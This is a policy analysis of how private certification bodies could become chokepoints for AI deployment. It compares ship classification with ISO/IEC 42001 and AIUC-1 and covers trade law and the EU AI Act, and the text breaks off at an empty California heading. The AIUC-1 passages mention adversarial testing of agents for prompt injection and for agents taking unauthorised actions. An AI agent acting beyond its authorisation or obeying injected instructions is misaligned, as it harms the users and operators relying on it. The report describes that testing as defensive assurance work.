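# Private certification bodies as chokepoints for international AI deployment

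## How certification works, for a ship and for an AI system

Certification is a judgement by an independent organisation that a product, company or system meets a written standard. Private firms and associations make many of these judgements. They certify ships, factories and electrical goods, and they have also certified AI companies since the first international standard for managing artificial intelligence appeared in December 2023.

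A government can keep an AI product out of its market by passing a law, which courts can review and a later parliament can repeal. A private certificate can have much the same effect without legislation, once enough buyers, insurers or regulators in enough countries refuse to deal with sellers who lack it. The standard is then a de facto requirement, meaning that sellers cannot do without it in practice even though no law imposes it. If nobody will accept a rival body's certificate instead, the body that issues it is also a chokepoint. Which AI products people abroad can buy then depends partly on who pays the certifier, who owns it, whom it may turn away and who can sue it, though these look like its private business. A similar system has existed in shipping for more than two centuries.

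### Who does what

The organisation that writes a standard often does not certify compliance with it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, writes standards on subjects from household goods to AI, but says it neither performs certification nor issues certificates. Private certification bodies do that. A relying party, such as a buyer or an insurer, then acts on a certificate it did not commission.

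Accreditation bodies assess certifiers. Most countries leave this to one national organisation, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain or the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for their work, but leaves each of them to decide whether to seek accreditation. An unaccredited firm can therefore sell certificates of conformity to an ISO standard, and how much they are worth depends on whether the party relying on them checks that the firm is accredited.

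Accreditation also helps a certificate gain recognition in other countries. DNV, a Norwegian firm that certifies management systems and classifies ships, says in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that members of the International Accreditation Forum, the accreditors' worldwide association, had to treat one another's accredited certifiers as equivalent. The Global Accreditation Cooperation has since taken over the Forum's role. DNV adds that for standards from outside ISO, the scheme owner, who owns the standard or mark, often decides who may certify. A scheme owner can therefore create a chokepoint by keeping the number of certifiers small, whereas anyone may audit against an ISO standard.

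Certification gets confused with self-declaration, testing, auditing and licensing. Quality Magazine quotes the official definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". "Third-party" means that the certifier must be independent of both seller and buyer. A company that announces its own compliance has made a self-declaration. Testing produces a measurement, such as a model's error rate on a set of questions, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. An audit gathers evidence and compares it with criteria. It may lead to a certificate, but companies also audit themselves. A licence is a state's permission to operate, without which operating is illegal. A certificate is compulsory only if a statute makes it so, which is partly the case in shipping.

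### The ship

Marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London started ship classification because they wanted to know the condition of the ships they insured. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), traces the practice to a committee formed in 1760 and a register for 1764 to 1766. The committee graded hulls from A down to U and equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is where "A1" comes from. Most grades have since disappeared, and a ship today is either in class or out of it.

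A classification society writes its own technical rules and checks ships against them. Its engineers review the design plans. Its surveyors visit the shipyard and the factories that supply steel and engines, and they join the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the society issues a certificate of class, and after that the owner must submit the ship to periodic surveys.

Between surveys the society depends heavily on the owner, who must report any damage. IACS concedes that a surveyor may see the ship only once in twelve months, and the surveyor then examines a sample of the structure and machinery. Class rules also generally do not cover the crew's numbers and qualifications, the life-saving appliances or the way the ship manoeuvres. IACS warns readers that the certificate attests only that the ship complied with the society's rules, and that it is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness.

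De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* lists hull insurers, liability insurers, cargo owners, charterers and ship buyers among those who use a class certificate instead of inspecting a ship themselves. Cargo owners, he notes, hardly need to ask about class, since a ship without it will in all likelihood not be in service, which makes class a de facto requirement. The London P&I Club is a mutual insurer for shipowners' liabilities, and its rulebook, *The Protecting and Indemnity (P&I) Rules & Clauses 2026/2027*, devotes one of its main rules to classification, inspection and statutory requirements.

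The work described so far is private, done under a contract between a classification society and a shipowner or shipyard. The public side begins with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. International law obliges that country to keep its ships safe, and conventions negotiated at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, set out what it must check. Many flag states lack the engineers and worldwide offices to do this. Virtually all of them delegate some or all of the work, according to a presentation from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Asia. In practice, they delegate it to classification societies, which are called recognised organisations when they work for a flag state in this way.

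IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), whose main parts have been mandatory since 2015, sets rules for recognised organisations and the flag states that authorise them. A recognised organisation may not design, build, own or maintain what it certifies. It may not depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue. It must use surveyors whom it alone employs, except for radio surveys, and it must publish the status of the ships it has certified. The flag state must not authorise an organisation to do work beyond its capabilities.

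The same surveyor may inspect a ship for both its classification society and its flag state, and the two roles are hard to separate. The main safety convention, SOLAS, requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised classification society, or national standards that are equally safe. Following a private rulebook is therefore one of two ways to meet this treaty requirement. According to IACS, when a flag state accepts a class survey as evidence of legal compliance, that survey has, in practice, the status of a state survey.

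A decision made under a private contract can lead to a ship losing its statutory certificates. If an IACS member suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it notifies the flag state and publishes the fact, and the flag state then generally invalidates the statutory certificates for construction and equipment. Under the RO Code, before a recognised organisation issues statutory certificates to a ship that has lost class, or is changing class for safety reasons, it must let the flag state decide whether a full inspection is necessary.

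The last step is port state control, in which inspectors from the country whose port a foreign ship enters can board it, look at its certificates and condition, and detain it. The country whose coast is at risk can therefore check for itself a ship that someone else has passed. The RO Code obliges recognised organisations to cooperate with these inspectors and lists detentions among the things the organisations should consider when monitoring their own work. Charterers, especially oil companies, also send inspectors to judge whether a ship suits a particular cargo or voyage. IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* stresses that this private "vetting" does not result in a legal certificate.

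More than fifty organisations offer some form of classification, but the rules of IACS's twelve members cover over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to REMPEC's *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)*. On those figures, the twelve acting together could come close to being a chokepoint, though no single society is one.

### The AI company

Now suppose a company sells recruitment software built on someone else's language model and wants a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 AI management standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text, sets out what the company would have to do.

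The company first identifies its role (developer, provider, user) and sets the scope of its "management system", the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it handles AI. Top management adopts an AI policy. The company then writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and assesses how its software could affect the business, individuals and society. For the recruitment tool, that would presumably include unfair rejection of applicants. A separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse.

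Next, the company chooses controls, which are measures to reduce the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, covering the origin of training data, event logs, a channel for outsiders to report harm and other matters. The company does not have to adopt them all, but it must compare its choices with the list and record its reasons for including or excluding each control in a "statement of applicability". Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The company continues with internal audits, management reviews and corrections for as long as it wants to keep the certificate.

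An outside auditor checks whether all this exists and whether the company operates it. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), of the American audit firm Schellman, describe the auditor's work in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*. They expect to see the impact assessment, a register in which the company logs and tracks its risks, and the statement of applicability. They add that the certificate covers "a very explicit scope" that names the AI systems included. Buyers have reason to read the scope carefully, because a large company can have one division certified and leave out the rest. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hold the certificate for parts of their AI operations.

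Auditors have rules of their own in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 as an AI-specific supplement to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The final draft, which ISO (2025) had circulated earlier that year, bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under the name "inspection" or "assessment". An audit team must collectively know AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The certifier must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers failures in the client's organisational duties under the standard, but the draft expressly excludes product liability.

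National accreditors have moved quickly to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman (2026) says it was the first certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. UKAS ran a pilot in which it witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, and it named seven certifiers in the first group, with twelve more to follow. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first of these to be accredited. BSI (2025) announced its accreditation on 17 November 2025, although CEPA dates it to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. In its announcement, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, a warning that also promotes its own services. By March 2026 BSI (2026) held Dutch, British and American accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's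 *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported that UKAS had approved a second British certifier. A company that falls out with its certifier can therefore go to another.

| | Ship | AI company with ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the standard | Classification society (class rules); states through the IMO (statutory rules) | ISO and IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart |
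| Object of the examination | The structure and machinery of one ship | Procedures and records for the AI systems in scope |
| Issuer of the certificate | Classification society | Private certification body |
| Check on the issuer | Flag state, for delegated work; IACS's quality scheme, for its members | National accreditation body, if the certifier opts for one |
| Main relying parties | Insurers, charterers, cargo owners, flag and port states | Business customers |
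| Effect of withdrawal | Flag state generally invalidates statutory certificates | Loss of a commercial credential |

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of a ship's flag state. Governments have no role in the process, and any legal force has to come from separate laws, such as those that designate "notified bodies" in the European Union or "independent verification organisations" in American states.

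### Certified company, untested product

The second row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is safe. A classification surveyor inspects the ship itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company runs itself. The resulting management-system certificate attests that certain processes are in place, which is far from a judgement on how the AI system behaves. For example, one of the 38 controls requires the company to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and to specify criteria for doing so, but neither that control nor the rest of the standard sets a pass mark. Two companies with very different appetites for risk can therefore hold the same certificate, each having met its own criteria. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from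 bias.

There is still a reasonable case for certifying the process. An AI product can change every few weeks, and some systems keep learning while in use, so a test result soon goes out of date. A company with a working procedure for testing each new version may catch faults that a yearly outside test would miss. But this gives buyers no reason to treat the certificate as a finding about the product.

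Shipping certifies both management systems and products. The RO Code lists certification under the International Safety Management Code, which covers how a company manages the safety of its ships, separately from the certificates for a ship's construction and equipment. ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles the management certification. The AI equivalent of the construction and equipment certificates would be a product certificate under ISO/IEC 17065. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can incorporate a company's management-system certificate to avoid checking the same things twice.

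AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), is closer to a product certificate. According to Schellman, certification involves testing the agent against thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents and retesting its behaviour every quarter, which is much closer to what a worried buyer wants to know. However, the scheme combines roles that the ISO system keeps separate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. AIUC's business also includes insurance for the same kind of agent. A seller that AIUC turned down could not obtain the certificate by hiring a different auditor.

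## When a voluntary AI standard becomes a condition of sale

A refusal from AIUC hurts a seller only if customers insist on an AIUC-1 certificate. A seller refused an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by one firm can seek one from another, but it might one day lose most of its business customers if it has no certificate.

The ISO standard would then be a de facto requirement, but none of its certifiers would be a chokepoint. Whether either term applies depends on the market. A firm that sells games may not need a certificate that every American bank demands.

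### Four conditions for a chokepoint

A private body becomes an international chokepoint when four things are true of its certificate:

1. Relying parties insist on it. They turn away sellers who lack it, as opposed to merely preferring those who have it.
2. Substitutes are few. Relying parties will not take a rival certificate, a one-off assessment or the seller's own evidence instead.
3. New certifiers face barriers, such as a licence, a scarce skill or a scheme owner's permission.
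4. Relying parties in other countries accept it.

A voluntary AI standard becomes a de facto requirement when buyers insist on it and no substitute is available. If new certifiers can enter the market easily, though, sellers can still shop around among them. The more countries accept a certifier's decisions, the more markets a refusal affects.

Standards, certifiers or accreditors can be scarce, and each kind of scarcity gives a different kind of power. The owner of an irreplaceable standard can change the rules for every seller at once, but it cannot decide which sellers are certified if independent firms do the certifying. A sole certifier can refuse a particular seller a certificate. A sole accreditor can disqualify a certifier and so devalue the certificates of all that certifier's clients.

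ISO standards are fairly open on all three counts. Anyone can buy ISO/IEC 42006, the rulebook for AI certifiers, from ISO for 159 Swiss francs. A certifier can also apply to a foreign accreditor, as the German firm DQS did when it obtained American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

### How buyers and insurers impose a standard

Buyers ask for certificates because they struggle to judge AI systems themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell a good product from an imitation discount everybody's claims, so a firm that spends money on safety cannot charge extra for it. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially,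 but only 14% of whom rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This is indirect evidence, because the paper argues for a new certification scheme and investors are not customers. Still, a procurement department that had the same trouble assessing risks would have reason to want an outsider's certificate.

The simplest way for a buyer to require a voluntary AI standard is to write it into a contract or an invitation to tender. Large companies go further and run standing programmes for all their suppliers. Microsoft's *SSPA* page describes a programme for suppliers worldwide that handle personal or confidential data for the company or use AI systems in their work for it. New suppliers cannot start work until they complete the compliance process. According to Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the company's purchasing software checks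 that a supplier's status is "Green" before an engagement goes ahead. If a supplier misses its 90-day deadline, its status turns "Red" and it gets no new purchase orders within the programme's scope.

This programme does not require ISO/IEC 42001. It requires every supplier of AI systems, whether it develops them or deploys somebody else's, to obtain independent assurance, and the certificate is one of two ways to provide it. The other is an assessment against Section K, the AI part of Microsoft's own supplier requirements. The company's demands on other suppliers are a useful comparison:

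| Supplier's work for Microsoft | Evidence required | Room for alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Handling payment cards | PCI DSS compliance | No other standard; at lower transaction volumes a signed self-assessment can be enough |
| Software as a service | ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, if the contract calls for it | Another certification, if the contract names one |
| AI systems | Independent assurance on Section K | ISO/IEC 42001 or a separate assessment |

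The supplier also has a wide choice of assessor for Section K, although Microsoft makes outside assurance compulsory. Microsoft publishes a list of preferred firms but accepts others, including members of the main accountancy bodies, qualified ISO auditors and people with credentials from recognised privacy or security associations.

Even so, the arrangement may favor the certificate in the long run. A letter confirming compliance with Section K is useful mainly to Microsoft, whereas a supplier can show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to every customer. Suppliers with several large customers, each with its own questionnaire, therefore have reason to choose the certificate even if none requires it. Once most suppliers hold it, a buyer loses little by dropping the alternative.

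Insurers can make a certificate a condition of sale less directly, by refusing to cover sellers who lack one or charging them more. If customers require sellers to carry insurance, sellers may then need the certificate even though no customer asked for it. Marine insurers have long used ship classification this way. The clearest example in AI is AIUC. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC's certification gives access to insurance for AI agents, which AIUC also sells. Other insurers would have to adopt the same condition before insurance could shut an uncertified seller out of a market.

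### SOC 2 and PCI DSS as precedents

Two older security standards became conditions of sale by different routes. SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls, such as those that protect customers' data. In the more demanding version, Type 2, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they were well designed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the criteria, and only licensed independent accountants may assess against them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

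SOC 2 spread customer by customer. In *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes*, Orloff calls SOC 2 Type 2 a de facto requirement. By his account, such requirements develop as prospective customers ask questions, lawyers change contract wording, and procurement departments add the report to their filters. Eventually, vendors without it don't make the shortlist. Orloff is a security executive who advises A-LIGN, a firm that sells these assessments. But Microsoft's rules fit his account at least partly, since they accept a SOC 2 report as evidence on security, though not on privacy or AI.

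A seller that needs a SOC 2 report can choose among accounting firms, so no single firm is a chokepoint, but they all apply criteria set by the AICPA. The AICPA opened a consultation on changes to those criteria in October 2026, and whatever it decides will apply to every company whose customers expect the report.

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, had much more concentrated backing. The card networks set up the council that maintains it, and they control the ability to take card payments, which most shops cannot replace. They also set the thresholds that determine whether a company needs an outside assessor or may fill in a questionnaire. Microsoft acknowledges that it must comply, and it passes the obligation on to suppliers that handle card data on its behalf. The standard therefore reaches firms that may have no dealings with a card network.

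PCI DSS assessors compete with one another too. One of them, Schellman, also audits against SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. A seller can change its assessor, but it cannot expect the card networks to accept a more convenient standard in place of PCI DSS.

AI has no close counterpart to the card networks. The nearest would be the few cloud companies through which many businesses get AI models, if they all required the same certificate to list a product. Without a group that imposes such a requirement, an AI standard is more likely to follow the slower course of SOC 2.

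### Do buyers insist on ISO/IEC 42001?

The big cloud providers and, according to CEPA, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which CEPA calls "AI's first global trust mark". This shows that large suppliers think the certificate is worth having, but not that anybody would have refused to buy from them without it, and it is hard to imagine many customers dropping Microsoft over it. The certificates can also be narrow. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.

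Orloff makes the strongest claim about demand, citing A-LIGN's 2026 benchmark report, which found that customers directly ask four in five organisations how they manage AI risk. A-LIGN gains if readers conclude that they need a certificate. More importantly, the figure doesn't show how many customers ask for ISO/IEC 42001, let alone make it a condition of sale.

The same article contains better, though less convenient, evidence. Orloff reports that some vendors tell prospects the certificate is "on our roadmap", and that prospects currently accept this answer. If a promise to get certified later is enough to close a deal, the certificate is not yet a condition of sale. He expects it to become one within two years, partly because of the European Union's obligations for high-risk AI systems, which he dates to 2026. CEPA notes that the EU has since postponed some of the most demanding obligations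 to 2027 and 2028, which weakens one of the reasons for his forecast.

The number of certificates also seems to be small. BSI (2026), a certifier with an incentive to overstate demand, acknowledged in April 2026 that only a small number of organisations had so far met the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and does not list ISO/IEC 42001. That omission is weak evidence of low demand, because few accredited certificates could have existed by the end of 2024. The American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for the AI standard only in September of that year, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that certifies against it.

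Companies also have alternatives to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Microsoft's suppliers can choose a Section K assessment instead. The US government promotes a risk-management framework that was developed by its standards agency, NIST, and that companies can follow without any official certificate. Companies subject to the EU's AI Act will have European standards written for that law, which CEPA says overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 but are not interchangeable with it.

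The law does not require certification either. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework among the benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk-management programme was reasonable. But a company could use another recognised framework, and the Act did not require a certificate. CEPA describes voluntary guidance and testing in Singapore, a promotion-focused law in Japan and reliance on existing regulators in Britain.

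New certifiers have entered the market without much trouble. Sensiba obtained its accreditation in May 2025, eight months after ANAB granted its first. By July 2026, Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) advertised accreditation from Accredia, the Italian accreditor. ISO/IEC 42006 places real demands on audit teams, but firms that already certify other management systems can evidently meet them.

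ISO/IEC 42001 does well on acceptance across borders because accreditors recognize one another's accreditations. This recognition may not work perfectly, since BSI holds three national accreditations when one should in theory be enough, though the extra ones may just be for marketing.

ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has the international reach of a chokepoint, but too few customers insist on it, and the barriers to becoming a certifier are too low. If demand grows as Orloff predicts, the standard could become a requirement in practice. Even then, a single certifier would become a chokepoint only if many certifiers merged or accreditation became much stricter.

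### AIUC-1

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser notes that the standard covers risks outside the scope of older certificates, such as an agent taking actions nobody authorised, or "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

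The assessment has two parts. An auditor examines the company's policies and operational controls and, according to Sensiba, its production code, configuration and logs. AIUC separately attacks the agent with test prompts. When KPMG had one of its own platforms certified under AIUC-1, the platform underwent more than 900 technical tests covering invented facts, unsafe content, risky subjects and prompt injection (KPMG, 2026). Schellman and Sensiba report thousands of adversarial scenarios or prompts. The figures could be compatible because one test may use several prompts, but a buyer should ask how many apply to the agent being sold.

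AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, but the audit of controls is annual. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, so a certificate may not cover the version a customer will use. Vendors can meet some controls on safety and social impact with documents alone.

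Take-up has been quick for a new private scheme. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a finance-software company, joined them in November. The consortium of corporate security chiefs that advises on the standard grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 in August. These are signs of interest, but most of the figures come from AIUC, its auditors or its clients, and joining the consortium does not commit a member to turning away uncertified vendors. Zeltser advises vendors that the clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it, and he treats whether they do as an open question.

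Two partnerships could change that. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, began letting companies add an optional AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification in October, which they presented as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments.

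The link with SOC 2 is probably the more important of the two. Many corporate customers already ask their software vendors for a SOC 2 report. If accountants offer AIUC-1 in the same package, a procurement department can add it to a form it already uses without learning about a new scheme. But the combination is only weeks old, and the fact that accountants offer it doesn't show that customers will demand it.

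AIUC-1 differs sharply from ISO/IEC 42001 in its barriers to entry. It has plenty of auditors. Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls. But AIUC itself accredits them. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, after a provisional period during which AIUC-1's rules required it to undergo a witness audit, which an assessor observes. Because AIUC alone issues the certificate, having more auditors makes the preparation easier to buy but doesn't give a rejected vendor another issuer to try.

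Substitutes are harder to assess. Sensiba claims that no other certification for agents combines such a review of code and logs with adversarial testing, but it sells the audits. A buyer could commission its own security test or accept a vendor's existing reports. BSI's involvement gives the scheme a route into Britain and beyond, but the scheme's publicly named auditors and clients are still largely American.

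AIUC is already the sole issuer of its certificate, a position no ISO/IEC 42001 certifier holds. It lacks proof that customers will refuse to buy without that certificate. If a few large buyers or insurers required AIUC-1, it could become a chokepoint much faster than the ISO standard, because AIUC would not have to displace competing issuers.

### What trade law says about private standards

An exporter facing a foreign government's product rules can ask its own government to challenge them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The grounds for challenging a private standard there are much weaker. The relevant treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, defines a "technical regulation" as a document with which compliance is mandatory, and a "standard" as one that a recognised body has approved and with which compliance is voluntary.

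An annex to the treaty contains a Code of Good Practice for bodies that write standards. A body that accepts the Code agrees to treat foreign products no less favourably than domestic ones and to avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade. It should base its work on international standards where suitable ones exist. It must publish its work programme at least every six months and normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft.

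Governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies comply. For private standards bodies, Article 4 requires governments only to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them", and Article 8 applies the same wording to private organisations that check conformity. The treaty does not define which measures are reasonable, and a government can plausibly say it has no power to rewrite a company's purchasing terms.

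Lawyers also disagree about which private schemes count. The treaty does not define a "recognised body". A national standards institute qualifies, but a group of retailers or a start-up such as AIUC may not. The WTO's members faced this problem in 2005, when St Vincent and the Grenadines complained about EurepGAP, a farming standard created by European retailers that banana growers had to meet to supply British supermarkets. The complaint came under a related agreement on food safety and plant and animal health. The members discussed private standards for years afterwards but could not agree on how to define them.

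WTO law can sometimes treat a voluntary label as mandatory. In a 2012 case about tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the American "dolphin-safe" label was a technical regulation, even though shops could legally sell tuna without it, because American law set the only conditions under which anyone could make a claim about dolphin safety. That reasoning would help an exporter if a government made one AI certificate the only legal basis for some claim. It would help little against a condition that private buyers adopted on their own, because WTO disputes are between governments.

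The treaty covers only goods, but much AI software reaches customers as an online service. The separate agreement on services applies to private bodies only when they exercise powers delegated by a government. It might therefore cover a certifier's work under a statute, but would not cover its work for commercial customers.

Trade law may help ISO/IEC 42001 spread. The treaty on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government regulating AI in physical products could therefore cite an ISO standard as a defence against complaints. This defence is less certain to work for a standard about company management, such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the treaty's definition refers to products and to related processes and production methods.

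### Who bears the cost

The seller usually pays for the assessment at first. Microsoft tells suppliers that they must pay for their own assessments and that the price varies with the scale and scope of the data processing. Whether customers eventually bear the cost depends on competition, since a supplier with few rivals can raise its prices but one that is easily replaced may have to absorb the expense.

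Small firms suffer most because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose certification costs $50,000 a year in fees and staff time. That is 5% of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $1 billion. Actual prices rise somewhat with company size, but hardly a thousandfold. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the cost of duplication between ISO and European standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

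Holding one certificate makes the next cheaper to get. Orloff says that companies with SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 already have much of the foundation for ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba says that holders of ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1. Both have something to sell, but the overlap is real, and it favours established companies over new entrants that need all of these certificates at once.

PCI DSS offers one remedy, since companies with fewer card transactions can often complete a questionnaire instead of hiring an assessor. The same approach could work for AI, although the number of transactions may be a poor guide to the harm an AI system could do, because even a tiny company can sell an agent with access to a hospital's records.

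Exporters from poorer countries face these costs and others. If no local certifier has the right accreditation, they must pay a foreign one, possibly in a stronger currency. Local capacity is growing in some places. In India, for example, the accreditor NABCB has drawn up the paperwork for assessing AI certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006 (*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, 2026). Certifiers can therefore apply, but the document doesn't show that any have been approved. Some exporters must also translate the buyer's requirements. Microsoft publishes its supplier requirements in English, French, Simplified Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and suppliers who work in other languages must arrange their own translations.

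Exporters also have unequal chances to influence the rules. Countries take part in ISO's work through their national standards bodies, although poorer ones cannot afford to send many experts. The AIUC-1 consortium, by contrast, consists of security leaders from companies in the Fortune 1000, a ranking of American businesses. A software firm in Nairobi or Dhaka could be bound by a standard that its prospective customers helped to shape but its own government had no part in.

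## Laws that give private AI assessors official force

Customers and insurers decide what a voluntary AI certificate is worth to a seller, but a legislature can raise its value by attaching a legal consequence to it. From weakest to strongest, a private assessment can have these effects:

1. None. It matters only to people who choose to rely on it.
2. Evidence in court. A company facing a lawsuit over some harm can point to the assessment, and the judge or jury decides how much it proves.
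3. A presumption of compliance. Authorities or courts assume that the company met its legal duty unless somebody proves otherwise.
4. A shield from liability. Injured people cannot win damages even if they prove that the company was careless.
5. A precondition of sale. The company may not sell the product without a favourable assessment.

A seller that fails to get an assessment is shut out of the market only at step five. At steps two to four, it loses an advantage but can still sell. A law can also require a company to undergo an assessment but not to pass it, in which case the assessor can embarrass the company but cannot keep its product from customers.

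The European Union uses the third and fifth steps. California and Connecticut have chosen the second, and Illinois has made audits compulsory for the largest developers. A promise that American AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 is still at the first step.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 follows the pattern of the EU's older rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. It is illegal to sell a "high-risk" AI system until the provider has put it through a conformity assessment, signed a declaration of conformity and attached the CE mark. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Only some high-risk systems need an outside assessor.

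The AI Act lists eight areas of sensitive use, including hiring, education, policing and border control. In seven of them, the provider does the assessment itself. Hiring is one of the seven, so the recruitment-software company that wanted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show its customers would not need outside approval under the Act.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition and emotion recognition. Providers may assess their own biometric systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to assess products under EU law. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

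Outside assessment is also compulsory for AI in products that already need it under other EU laws. For example, software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs a notified body's approval as a medical device, and the AI Act adds its own requirements to that examination. These products and some biometric systems cannot legally be sold in the EU without a private body's approval.

A provider may hire a notified body anywhere in the EU, so it can shop around. The certificate is valid in all 27 member states, and the CE mark then lets the provider sell the system there. Certificates for the listed uses last up to four years, and those for AI in regulated products up to five. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. National authorities can still restrict a certified system that turns out to be dangerous. Organisations outside the EU can act as notified bodies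 only if their home country has an agreement with the EU.

No single notified body is a chokepoint under these rules, because a provider can apply to another. The organisations that write the standards have fewer rivals. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to draft European standards for the Act. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers, whether or not anyone has certified the system. Following a harmonised standard can also let a biometrics provider do without a notified body.

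CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written for the AI Act in July 2026, more than a year after the Commission's original deadline for the whole set. Each standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it addresses, so providers need several. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, to 2027 for the listed uses and to 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, the only reason the Act gives anyone to hire a notified body is to prepare for them.

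ISO/IEC 42001 has no official standing in Europe yet, but it could acquire some. In November 2025 CEN and CENELEC put forward a draft European standard that reproduces the text of ISO/IEC (2023), and its catalogue entry lists publication for January 2028. Even then, the standard would create no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited it. The Commission has good reason to hesitate, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, while the AI Act sets requirements for the system itself.

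Under the Act, the Commission directly supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and they need no notified body. American lawmakers, by contrast, have mostly proposed private assessors for the largest models and paid less attention to ordinary products.

### What California enacted

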